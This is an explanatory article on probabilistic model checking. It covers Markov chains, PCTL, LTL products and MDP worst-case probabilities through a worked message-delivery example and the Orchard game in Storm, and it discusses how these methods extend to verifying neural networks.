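# Probabilistic model checking and the verification of neural networks

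## Background: models, properties and neural networks

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to satisfy a stated property, using a mathematical model of the system's partly random behavior. The randomness can come from the design, as when a communication protocol waits a random time before resending a message, or from the surroundings, as when parts fail and sensors misread. *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2016) gives a typical property: an airbag deploys within 20 milliseconds of the trigger with probability at least 0.999. A program called a model checker computes the probability from a model of the airbag system and compares it with the threshold.

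For most of its history, the field verified systems whose workings people could write down, such as protocols, circuits and control software. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from data, so researchers have had to adapt the methods.

### Model checking and testing

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published the founding papers on ordinary, non-probabilistic model checking in 1981. In model checking, the user supplies a model and a property, and an algorithm decides whether the model satisfies the property.

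The model is a graph. Each node is a *state*, a description of the system complete enough to determine what can happen next, and each arrow is a transition from a state to a possible successor. A *path* is a sequence of states that follows the arrows, so every run of the system corresponds to a path. Properties are statements about paths. The simplest kind is a *safety property*, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, describe as "nothing bad happens". For example, a safety property might state that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. A single finite path to a bad state refutes a safety property.

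*Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) gives a small example of an error that most people miss at first. Three processes run in parallel and share a number x, which we can take to start at 0. Inc adds 1 whenever x is below 200, Dec subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and Reset sets x to 0 whenever x equals 200. Although each process checks x before changing it, x can leave the range 0 to 200 because another process can act between the check and the change. Suppose x is 200 and Dec checks that it is above 0. Before Dec subtracts, Reset checks that x equals 200 and sets it to 0. Dec then subtracts 1, and x becomes −1.

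A tester could run this program for a long time without hitting that order of steps, but a model checker will find it. A state consists of the value of x and the position of each process (about to check, or about to change), which gives 201 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,608 combinations with x in the allowed range. The algorithm starts from the initial state, adds every state one transition away, then repeats this from the states it has just added. If it meets a state with x out of range, it returns the path that led there, called a counterexample. If a round adds nothing new, the search has covered every reachable state, and no run of the model, however long, can break the property. This is why Kwiatkowska writes in *Research Overview* that model checking, "unlike testing, amounts to a mathematical proof". In practice, counterexamples matter at least as much as proofs, and Clarke remarks that some people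 use model checking only to find them.

The number of states that an exhaustive search must cover can grow exponentially with the size of the system. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, and a counter with n bits has 2ⁿ. Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and much of the field's work since 1981 has tried to overcome it. The model must also be faithful to the system, or a proof about it may be of little use to the people who use the system. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sifakis put building a faithful model first among the method's limitations, and said that nobody knew how to do it for software running together with its hardware.

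A model checker's verdict also covers only the instance that was modelled. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting configurations are slowest, on average, for a randomised algorithm that lets a ring of processes recover from errors. A probabilistic model checker supported the conjecture on the cases they tried, but the general proof took over ten more years (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*).

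### Sound, complete and probably sound

A verification method is *sound* if its positive and negative verdicts are always correct, given its model. It is *complete* if it reaches a verdict on every instance, given enough time. Neither property alone makes a method useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Exhaustive search of a finite graph is both sound and complete. Many methods for neural networks give up completeness to gain speed. They compute a rough enclosure of the network's possible outputs, return "safe" if the whole enclosure is safe, and otherwise return "unknown".

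Usage of "sound" and "complete" varies. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), for instance, applies "sound" only to positive verdicts and counts the correctness of negative verdicts as part of completeness.

A method is *probably sound* if its verdict is correct except with a stated small probability. Statistical model checking, for example, simulates many random runs of a model and estimates the probability of a property from the share of runs that satisfy it. An unlucky sample can lead to a wrong verdict, but the statistical guarantee limits how often this happens. Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace much of the development of statistical model checking to biology, where the models were Markov chains (random processes with fixed probabilities of moving from state to state) and the questions concerned a limited period.

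### A neural network as a function

The networks in most verification research are feed-forward: numbers enter at one end, pass through a fixed series of layers, and leave at the other, with no loops. Write V₁ for the list of input numbers and Vᵢ for the values at layer i. Each hidden layer computes

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

The matrix Wᵢ and the list Bᵢ hold the weights and biases learned in training. A layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds the biases, and applies the ReLU, which replaces every negative result with 0. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. A classifier has one output per class, and its decision is the class with the largest output.

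Kwiatkowska and Zhang use an example small enough to work by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), both units of the first hidden layer equal 1. Then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9, and the decision is class 1. For every input, z₃ and z₄ are nonnegative, so y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0. Class 2 can therefore tie with class 1 when both outputs are 0, but its output can never be higher. This argument is a simple example of verification because it proves a statement about infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do.

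Real networks rarely allow such shortcuts, but verification can use their structure. Every ReLU is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods for linear inequalities can settle questions about it. However, a network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, which is 16 for the network above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

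### Why a trained network does not fit the classical picture

Classical model checking needs a graph with a manageable number of states and a written statement of what the system should do, but a trained neural network usually comes with neither.

A feed-forward network evaluates a function once, rather than moving from state to state over time. Treating every possible input as a starting state would give too many states to list, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images just 28 pixels square with 256 shades per pixel, a format used for handwritten digits. The intermediate values are no easier to list. A small digit classifier in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) has 21,632 units in its first layer alone. Some researchers do turn networks into finite automata, which are classical state graphs. *Model checking deep neural networks*,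 a 2025 review, tabulates twelve studies, five of which take this approach. All five deal with either recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and so have something like states, or binarized networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

The deeper problem is the missing specification. Huang and colleagues observe that image-classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". Ideally the network would agree with a human observer, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels a human would call a car, which is largely why networks are trained for the task.

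Researchers therefore verify partial specifications. A specification usually pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output, and it holds if every input satisfying the precondition leads to an output satisfying the postcondition. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a network that steers a vehicle, where the precondition describes a position close to an obstacle and the postcondition concerns the action that would cause a collision. For image classifiers, the standard specification is adversarial robustness, which requires that no input within a given distance of a reference image changes the decision.

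Robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one image, and it does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit throughout the neighbourhood is perfectly robust there. Robustness also depends on a human judgement about which images look alike. Huang and colleagues let the user choose the region and assume that every point in it would look the same to a human, but no algorithm checks this assumption.

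### From randomised algorithms to neural networks

Researchers developed probabilistic verification because randomised algorithms are hard to get right when several processes run at once. In the 1980s Vardi, Courcoubetis, Yannakakis and others devised algorithms for computing the probability that a program with random choices satisfies a property stated in temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. PCTL, a logic for stating bounds on such probabilities, followed in the 1990s. The PRISM model checker, under development from 1999 according to Kwiatkowska (2014), was first officially released in 2001 and made the theory usable by people who had not developed it. In one early success, PRISM's developers analysed how long Bluetooth devices take to find each other. They built 32 Markov chains with more than 30 billion states each and showed that the expected discovery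 time is at most 5.17 seconds, even from the worst starting configuration.

The verification of neural networks began later and separately. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella encoded an entire small network as a set of constraints for a solver. Two verifiers for deep networks appeared at the same conference in 2017. Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu divided the region around an image into finitely many steps and searched it exhaustively, layer by layer. Their method finds a misclassification if one exists for the chosen region and kinds of change, provided the steps are small enough that no class change between two neighbouring points is missed. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, to ReLUs. Their algorithm, Reluplex, temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one by one,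 and splits into the active and inactive cases only when repairs do not suffice. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units; earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Among other properties, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the technique to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

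Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford has worked on both probabilistic model checking and neural network verification. She has led PRISM's development since 2001 (BCS, 2020) and co-authored the 2017 verifier for image classifiers. In a 2016 talk on PRISM, she and her colleagues raised the question "Verification for machine learning?" and reported "some progress". In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2019), she pointed out that existing verifiers assumed fixed weights and so gave deterministic rather than probabilistic guarantees. The two lines of work had still not fully joined by 2025, when Kwiatkowska, in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, described the probabilistic tools as "limited to state-based models" and asked whether they could extend to neural networks.

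### Three places for chance

The answer depends on where the randomness enters, and there are three main possibilities.

The network can be a fixed function that receives random inputs. For example, a camera may add noise with a known distribution to a picture. Probabilistic robustness concerns the probability that the network's decision stays the same under such noise. It is appealing partly because, in Kwiatkowska's view, banning all adversarial examples is too strict. This problem involves no states or passage of time. Verification requires measuring how much of the input distribution falls in the region where the network decides correctly, and the boundary of that region can have an enormous number of flat pieces. In a related problem, the network is Bayesian, so each weight has a probability distribution. One can repeatedly draw a set of weights and run an ordinary verifier on the resulting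 fixed network, which is again statistical model checking.

The network can also choose actions in a random environment. It reads the current state and picks an action, chance determines the next state, and the cycle repeats. The natural model is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices. Once a trained network makes every choice, the model reduces to a Markov chain, and the question is again how probable it is that the system ever enters a crash state. Gros and colleagues analysed this in 2022 for networks that drive a vehicle on the Racetrack benchmark, using the Modest toolset, an existing probabilistic model checker. In Kwiatkowska's parking example, the network only converts the car's exact position into a perceived grid cell. A separate strategy chooses the manoeuvre, and the randomness comes from imprecise motion. Because positions are continuous in that example,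 the states have to be grouped into regions before an algorithm can analyse them.

Finally, the network can itself be a random generator. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A program draws a token at random from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. With the text so far as the state, this process is a Markov chain by construction, and no one has to estimate its transition probabilities because the network computes them. Both of the earlier obstacles are severe here, though. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and "the reply contains nothing harmful" is no easier to write down as a formal property than "the picture shows a car".

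## Checking a Markov chain against a probabilistic property

Suppose a device sends a message over an unreliable link. From the state "send", the link delivers the message with probability 0.9 and loses it with probability 0.1. From "lost", the device sends it again with probability 0.7 and abandons it with probability 0.3. A user might ask whether the message eventually arrives with probability at least 0.95, or at least 0.97, and how much a three-step deadline changes that probability. The system is small enough to carry out all of a model checker's steps by hand.

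### Markov chains and the probability of a path

A discrete-time Markov chain has a set S of states, one of which is the initial state, and a matrix T of transition probabilities. The entry T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, so each row of T adds up to 1. A labelling attaches to every state the basic facts that hold there, called atomic propositions. For the message, the matrix is:

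| From / to | send | lost | delivered | abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| lost | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| delivered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| abandoned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The state names can serve as the atomic propositions. "Delivered" and "abandoned" lead back to themselves because the definition requires every state to have a successor, even one where nothing more happens.

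The next state depends only on the current one, so these four states cannot describe a device that gives up after exactly five attempts. A modeller would have to make the number of attempts part of the state. Steps also have no duration in seconds. *Stochastic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2007) also covers continuous-time chains, which stay in each state for a random length of time.

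The probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities. For example, the path send, lost, send, delivered has probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063. But "the message eventually arrives" is a statement about infinite paths, and a single infinite path often has probability 0, as any particular endless sequence of coin tosses does. In general, we therefore cannot compute the probability of such a statement by adding up the probabilities of individual paths.

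A cylinder is the set of all infinite paths that begin with a given finite path, and its probability is the probability of that finite path. A standard theorem extends these probabilities uniquely to every set built from cylinders by complements and countable unions. Moshe Vardi proved in 1985 that every set of paths described by a temporal-logic formula can be built this way, so every such set has a well-defined probability. Pr_s(ψ) denotes the probability that a path starting in s satisfies the property ψ.

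For the message, the cylinders are easy to list. Delivery can come at the first attempt, or after one loss and one retry, or after two of each, and so on. These cases exclude each other, and each extra round of loss and retry multiplies the probability by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The total is

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.07) = 0.9 / 0.93 ≈ 0.968.

The sum is simple because the chain has a single loop. When thousands of loops overlap, nobody can write out all the cases, so the algorithm below uses equations instead.

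### The logic PCTL

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, in 1994. They adapted it from CTL, an older logic whose formulas can state that something happens on every path from a state, or on at least one. PCTL replaces "every" and "at least one" with a comparison between a probability and a threshold.

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a path. With the bounded until added to the grammar of Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, the two are:

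- state formulas: φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | P⋈p [ψ]
- path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ U≤k φ₂

Here a is an atomic proposition, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, and p is a number from 0 to 1. The path formulas have these meanings:

- X φ ("next"): the state after the first one satisfies φ.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): some state on the path satisfies φ₂, and every state before it satisfies φ₁.
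- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): the same, with φ₂ reached after at most k steps.
- F φ ("eventually"): short for true U φ. F≤k φ is the version with a deadline.

A state s satisfies P⋈p [ψ] exactly when Pr_s(ψ) ⋈ p. The opening questions then become P≥0.95 [F delivered], P≥0.97 [F delivered] and P≥0.95 [F≤3 delivered]. The formula P≥0.9 [¬lost U delivered] means that, with probability at least 0.9, the message arrives without ever being lost. It holds in "send". "Always" needs no separate operator, since a property holds throughout a path if its negation never occurs. The requirement that, with probability at least 0.99, φ always holds is therefore P≤0.01 [F ¬φ].

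Users often leave out the outermost threshold and write P=? [F delivered], which returns the probability itself. When they do need a threshold, it may be less arbitrary than it looks. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components and from a wider argument about what is acceptable in its intended use.

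### Probability 1 is weaker than "on every path"

The formula P≥1 [F delivered] can be true even when the CTL statement that the message arrives on every path is false. Suppose the device never gives up, so that "lost" leads back to "send" with probability 1. The first n attempts all fail with probability 0.1ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the message arrives with probability 1. But the chain still has a path that alternates between "send" and "lost" for ever, and the message never arrives on that path. An ordinary model checker, which ignores the probabilities, would return it as a counterexample to the CTL statement.

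The difference can arise only when there is no time limit. If a path breaks the property "delivered within three steps", its first three steps already show the failure, and a finite path always has positive probability. Similarly, P>0 [F delivered] holds exactly when the message arrives on some path, because any such path reaches "delivered" after finitely many steps.

In a finite chain, whether a property holds with probability 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. The device that never gives up delivers with probability 1 even over a link that loses 99% of messages, although it then needs 100 attempts on average. Large errors in the estimated probabilities don't change such a result, but the result doesn't show how long delivery will take. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that the earliest algorithms, from the 1980s, mainly checked whether properties hold with probability 0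 or 1.

### The checking algorithm

The algorithm works up the formula's parse tree, which has the atomic propositions as its leaves and the whole formula at its root. At each node it computes the set of states that satisfy that part of the formula. For "and" it takes the intersection of two sets, and for "not" it takes the complement of one. Only the P operator requires computing probabilities.

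For X φ, the algorithm writes the states that satisfy φ as a column of ones and zeros and multiplies it by T. For an until formula without a deadline, it begins with two graph searches:

- It searches backwards from the states that satisfy φ₂, passing only through states that satisfy φ₁. Any state that this search misses has probability 0. In the message chain the search starts at "delivered" and finds "send" and then "lost", but never "abandoned".
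- It then searches backwards from the probability-0 states, passing only through states that satisfy φ₁ and not φ₂. Any state that this search misses has probability 1. Starting from "abandoned", it finds "lost" and then "send", which leaves only "delivered".

Every remaining state gets an equation: its probability is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the chances of moving to them. For the message this gives

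x_send = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x_lost

x_lost = 0.7 × x_send + 0.3 × 0

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_send = 0.9 + 0.07 x_send, so x_send = 0.9/0.93 ≈ 0.968, the same value as the infinite sum. The probability from "lost" is about 0.677. The state "send" therefore satisfies P≥0.95 [F delivered] but not P≥0.97 [F delivered].

Without the search for probability-0 states, the equations can have wrong solutions. The equation for "abandoned" would be x_abandoned = x_abandoned, which every number satisfies. Setting x_abandoned to 1 makes x_lost and x_send equal 1 too, so a solver could report that delivery is certain.

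Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), prove that only one solution remains once the searches have fixed these states. Let B be the part of T that covers moves between the undecided states, and let d be the difference between two solutions. The fixed values cancel, so d = Bd, and applying this repeatedly gives d = Bⁿd for every n. The entries of Bⁿ are the probabilities of still being among the undecided states after n steps. These tend to 0 because every undecided state has a path out of this group, so d = 0. In the message chain, the probability of still being undecided is multiplied by 0.07 every two steps.

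The searches can also reduce the arithmetic. In a six-state example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, they settle four states and leave only two equations. One of the four moves to the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is, so it reaches the goal with probability 1, and the search establishes this without rounding. The two equations give 8/9 and exactly 0.8. A probability of exactly 0.8 satisfies "≥ 0.8" but not "> 0.8", so a rounding error in the last digit could reverse a verdict. Gaussian elimination solves small systems directly, but for large ones model checkers commonly use iterative methods that stop at an approximation.

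### Deadlines, nesting and expected costs

If the property has a deadline, there are no equations to solve. With zero steps left, a state has probability 1 if it satisfies φ₂ and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, a state that satisfies φ₁ but not φ₂ gets the weighted average of its successors' values for k − 1 steps, and all other states keep their values. This is the same as making every state that has already succeeded or failed lead only to itself, then multiplying the column of zero-step values by the transition matrix k times. In the message chain, "delivered" and "abandoned" already lead only to themselves.

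| Steps allowed | From "send" | From "lost" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.6741 |
| 5 | 0.96741 | 0.6741 |

The message arrives within three steps with probability 0.963, so P≥0.95 [F≤3 delivered] holds in "send". Allowing a fourth step does not raise this probability, because a loss and a retry together take two steps. As the deadline grows, the probability rises towards 0.968 but never exceeds it, so no deadline is long enough to meet a threshold of 0.97.

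P operators can be nested. For example, P≤0.2 [X ¬P≥0.95 [F delivered]] states that the next step leads, with probability at most 0.2, to a state from which delivery is less than 95% likely. The algorithm evaluates the inner formula first and finds that it holds in "send" and "delivered", so its negation holds in "lost" and "abandoned". One multiplication by T gives the probability of stepping into either of these: 0.1 from "send", 0.3 from "lost", 0 from "delivered" and 1 from "abandoned". The whole formula therefore holds in "send" and "delivered". When the algorithm evaluates the outer formula, it uses only whether the inner probability meets its threshold, so it treats a state from which delivery has a probability just under 0.95 the same as one from which delivery is impossible.

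An extension of PCTL deals with the expected values of quantities that accumulate along a run, which the literature usually calls rewards. If each visit to "send" adds a reward of 1 for the transmission, the expected number r of transmissions before the message is either delivered or abandoned satisfies r = 1 + 0.07r, so r = 1/0.93 ≈ 1.075. The expected number of transmissions until delivery, however, is infinite, because about 3% of messages never arrive and the definition that Kwiatkowska and Parker use assigns an infinite reward to any run that never reaches the target.

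The running time is linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the number of states. The algorithm visits each node of the parse tree once, and the slowest step at a node is solving a linear system, which takes about n³ operations by elimination for n undecided states. A deadline of k steps takes k multiplications. Checking a formula against a given chain is far easier than deciding whether any chain satisfies it. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide the second question for all PCTL formulas, so no general test can tell whether a specification contradicts itself.

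### Properties of whole paths

PCTL requires a P operator directly around every temporal operator, so it cannot directly express the probability that the message gets lost and still arrives afterwards. That property, F (lost ∧ F delivered), puts one "eventually" inside another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows such combinations and describes a path as a whole.

Model checkers commonly handle LTL by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels along a path and records progress towards satisfying the formula. Three automaton states are enough for the example: no loss so far, a loss but no delivery since, and a delivery after a loss. The model checker then combines the chain and the automaton into a larger chain called the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a chain state and an automaton state. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*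 (2015) defines the product so that (s, q) moves to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, s′) if reading the label of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each state has exactly one next state for each label. If a label allowed several next states, one move of the chain would lead to several pairs and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

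In the product, "send" becomes two states, one before any loss and one after. Delivery after a loss also has its own state, which a run reaches with probability 0.1 × 0.677 ≈ 0.068. Adding the 0.9 probability of delivery at the first attempt recovers the total delivery probability of 0.968.

Some LTL formulas concern what happens forever, such as "the device returns to its idle state infinitely often". These are usually checked with a Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a run based on which of its states recur infinitely often. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters a bottom strongly connected component (a set of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves) and then visits every state in it infinitely often. Runs that end in the same component of the product are therefore either all accepted or all rejected, apart from a set of runs with probability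 0. The probability of the formula equals the probability of reaching an accepting component, which can be computed with the linear equations described earlier.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis built such a combined chain for specifications given as automata. For LTL formulas on a Markov chain they used a different method, which removes the temporal operators one by one, starting with the innermost. For F delivered, their construction splits "send" and "lost" each into a copy from which the message will arrive and a copy from which it will not, and adjusts the transition probabilities to match. In the copies from which the message will arrive, the chance of a loss falls from 0.1 to 0.07, and "lost" leads back to "send" with probability 1, since a message that will arrive cannot be abandoned. A new atomic proposition marks these copies, along with "delivered", and replaces F delivered in the formula.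 Once all the temporal operators have been removed, the answer is the total initial probability of the states that satisfy the remaining formula.

Each round at most doubles the size of the chain. Testing whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 therefore takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula, and computing the exact probability takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. Translating the formula to a deterministic automaton can require much more computation. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites the standard bound on the automaton's number of states, which is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Less restrictive automata avoid the second exponential, and *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) describes algorithms based on them that use only polynomial memory, which is optimal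 in the complexity-theoretic sense. The dependence on formula size is often tolerable in practice because, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark, specifications tend to be short and programs large.

### Why the number of states explodes

State explosion affects Markov chains as much as ordinary models, so checking can be slow even though its running time is polynomial in the number of states. Users usually write a short description in a modelling language, with variables and components, and the model checker generates the chain from it.

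Ten devices like the one above, sharing one link, have 4¹⁰ combinations of states, about a million. Twenty have about 1.1 × 10¹², and storing one eight-byte probability for each combination would take almost nine terabytes. Because devices on a shared link affect one another, one cannot simply analyse a single device and multiply the results. This interaction is often the reason for building the model.

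Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, use a children's board game to show how the number of states grows, analysing it with the model checker Storm. The players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. The full game, with four trees of four pieces each, has around 22,500. Each state records the fruit left on every tree, the raven's position and the result of the roll. The fruit counts alone have 3² = 9 combinations in the small version and 5⁴ = 625 in the full one. The model is a Markov decision process because the players make some choices, but the number of states grows in the same way in a Markov chain.

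Probabilities add to the work of model checking. An ordinary model checker can stop as soon as it finds one path to a bad state, but a probabilistic one may need a value for every undecided state, and refuting a bound can take several paths. For example, no single path from "send" refutes the claim that delivery has probability at most 0.95. Delivery at the first attempt has probability 0.9, and adding the 0.063 for delivery at the second brings the total to 0.963, which exceeds the bound.

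The property can enlarge the model too, because the product for an LTL formula can have as many states as the number in the chain times the number in the automaton. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) uses the property to shrink the chain, replacing certain sequences of transitions with single transitions that leave the property's probability unchanged. The method often ran faster than Storm, particularly on complicated properties. In the message chain, such a shortcut could remove "lost", so that "send" would lead to "delivered" with probability 0.9, back to itself with 0.07 and to "abandoned" with 0.03. Eventual delivery would still have probability 0.9/0.93. However, the smaller chain would give the wrong answer for a three-step deadline, because a retry would take one step instead of two.

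## Choices as well as chances: worst-case probabilities in Markov decision processes

In the message chain, every transition had a known probability. Suppose that after a loss the device can either try again or wait, and nobody knows how its software decides. The designers may not have written that part yet, or the decision may depend on other programs running on the device. A Markov chain cannot represent this choice, because every transition in it must have a probability.

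Giving each option an assumed probability of 1/2 hides the worst case. Under that assumption, the device eventually tries again with probability 1, so the message arrives with probability 0.968, as before. But if the real software waits forever after a loss, only the first attempt counts, and the probability is 0.9.

### Policies and induced chains

A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps choice and chance apart. Like a chain, it has a set of states, an initial state and labels, but each state s also has a finite, nonempty set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ if the action in s is a, and for each s and a these probabilities add up to 1. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action in every state. The new version of the message example has a real choice only in "lost":

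| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| send | transmit | delivered 0.9, lost 0.1 |
| lost | retry | send 0.7, abandoned 0.3 |
| lost | wait | lost 1 |
| delivered | stay | delivered 1 |
| abandoned | stay | abandoned 1 |

A policy maps the path so far to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. It is memoryless if the result depends only on the current state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain. For a memoryless policy, this chain has the same states as the MDP, and the algorithms for Markov chains apply to it directly. A policy with memory, such as "wait three times, then retry", needs a larger chain whose states also record the contents of that memory.

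Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, distinguish planning, where the system controls the choices and the user wants the best policy, from verification, where an adversary is usually assumed to control them. In the robustness problems of later sections, an attacker chooses the network's input, and sensor noise is treated as chance. A trained network that steers a vehicle is a policy.

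### Minimum and maximum probabilities

With no probabilities for the choices, an MDP has no single probability of reaching a set T of target states. It has a range, and model checkers compute the two ends:

Pmin(s) = the infimum, over all policies σ, of the probability of reaching T from s under σ

Pmax(s) = the supremum of the same probabilities

From "send", the minimum probability of delivery is 0.9 (always wait) and the maximum is 0.968 (always retry).

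A PCTL formula holds in an MDP if it holds under every policy. A lower bound such as P≥0.95 [F delivered] is therefore a claim about the minimum probability, and an upper bound is a claim about the maximum. In the example, P≥0.95 [F delivered] and P<0.95 [F delivered] are both false, because the minimum is below 0.95 and the maximum is at least 0.95.

Both ends of the range satisfy the Bellman equations. A target state has x_s = 1, a state that cannot reach the target has x_s = 0, and for every other state

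x_s = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′

with "min" in place of "max" for the minimum. The sum runs over all states s′. The equations can have several solutions, and the probabilities are always the smallest one.

Haddad and Monmege (2016) prove in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that memoryless policies achieve both the minimum and maximum probabilities, even though the definitions allow policies with unlimited memory. For the minimum, consider any policy starting in s. After its first action, its probability from the next state is at least that state's minimum, whatever it remembers. So its probability from s is at least the sum in the Bellman equation for that action. If it picks the first action at random, the bound is an average of such sums, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. A policy that always takes an action with the smallest sum therefore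 achieves the minimum.

For the maximum, the last step can go wrong when actions tie. In the state "lost", waiting keeps the value at exactly 0.677, so it ties with retrying. A policy that always waits picks a maximising action every time but never delivers the message. The optimal memoryless policy has to choose a tied action that makes progress towards delivery.

Memory does help when there is a deadline. At the same junction, a driver may take the safe road with an hour left but the fast one with ten minutes left.

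### The Orchard game in Storm

The Orchard game, introduced earlier, illustrates the whole procedure on a model with decisions. In the full game, the die has one face for each of the four kinds of fruit, one for the raven and one for a basket. A fruit face lets the players pick that fruit if any is left, and the raven face moves the raven one step closer. The basket face lets them pick any fruit they like, which is the only choice in the game. Because the players cooperate, Volk and colleagues model them as one player. The model splits each round into a random roll and a response to it.

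Given the query Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"], Storm computes the highest probability of winning under any policy, which is 0.5712 for the small version and 0.6314 for the full game.

One position in the small version is simple enough to check by hand. Two apples and one cherry are left, the raven is two steps away, and the die has four faces: apple, cherry, basket and raven. Picking an apple leaves one fruit of each kind, from where the players win with probability 19/24. Picking the cherry leaves two apples, which gives 20/27. With the basket, the player should therefore take an apple. If the raven moves, the probability falls to 13/36. The Bellman equation for the position before the roll is

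x = ¼ · 19/24 + ¼ · 20/27 + ¼ · max(19/24, 20/27) + ¼ · 13/36 = 145/216 ≈ 0.671.

The apple is better because an empty tree wastes rolls: once the cherries are gone, the cherry face does nothing.

Along with the probability, Storm can return a memoryless policy that achieves it. In the full game the basket comes up in 3,120 states, which makes more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ memoryless policies, too many to try one by one. The policy that Storm extracts is a long table of states and actions, and compressing it gave a decision tree 15 layers deep. Volk and colleagues then let a synthesis tool build decision trees that could test which fruit tree was fullest. Within a minute it found a small one that amounts to taking fruit from the fullest tree.

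The extracted policy also induces a Markov chain, which can be used to check other properties. The probability that the players collect all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.773 under the policy for winning, and 0.912 under a policy chosen only for collecting the cherries.

### Value iteration and its stopping error

Linear programming can solve the Bellman equations exactly. To find the maximum probabilities, it minimises the sum of all x_s, subject to each x_s being at least the right-hand side for every action. Haddad and Monmege say that such exact methods do not seem to scale to large systems, and model checkers usually use value iteration instead.

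Value iteration works like the earlier calculation for deadlines, except that each round also takes the maximum or minimum over the actions, as in the Bellman equations. It starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. After n rounds, the value of a state is the optimal probability of reaching the target within n steps. The values never fall, never exceed the true probabilities, and converge to them. It is hard to know when to stop, and the traditional rule is to do so when no value changes by more than some small ε in a round.

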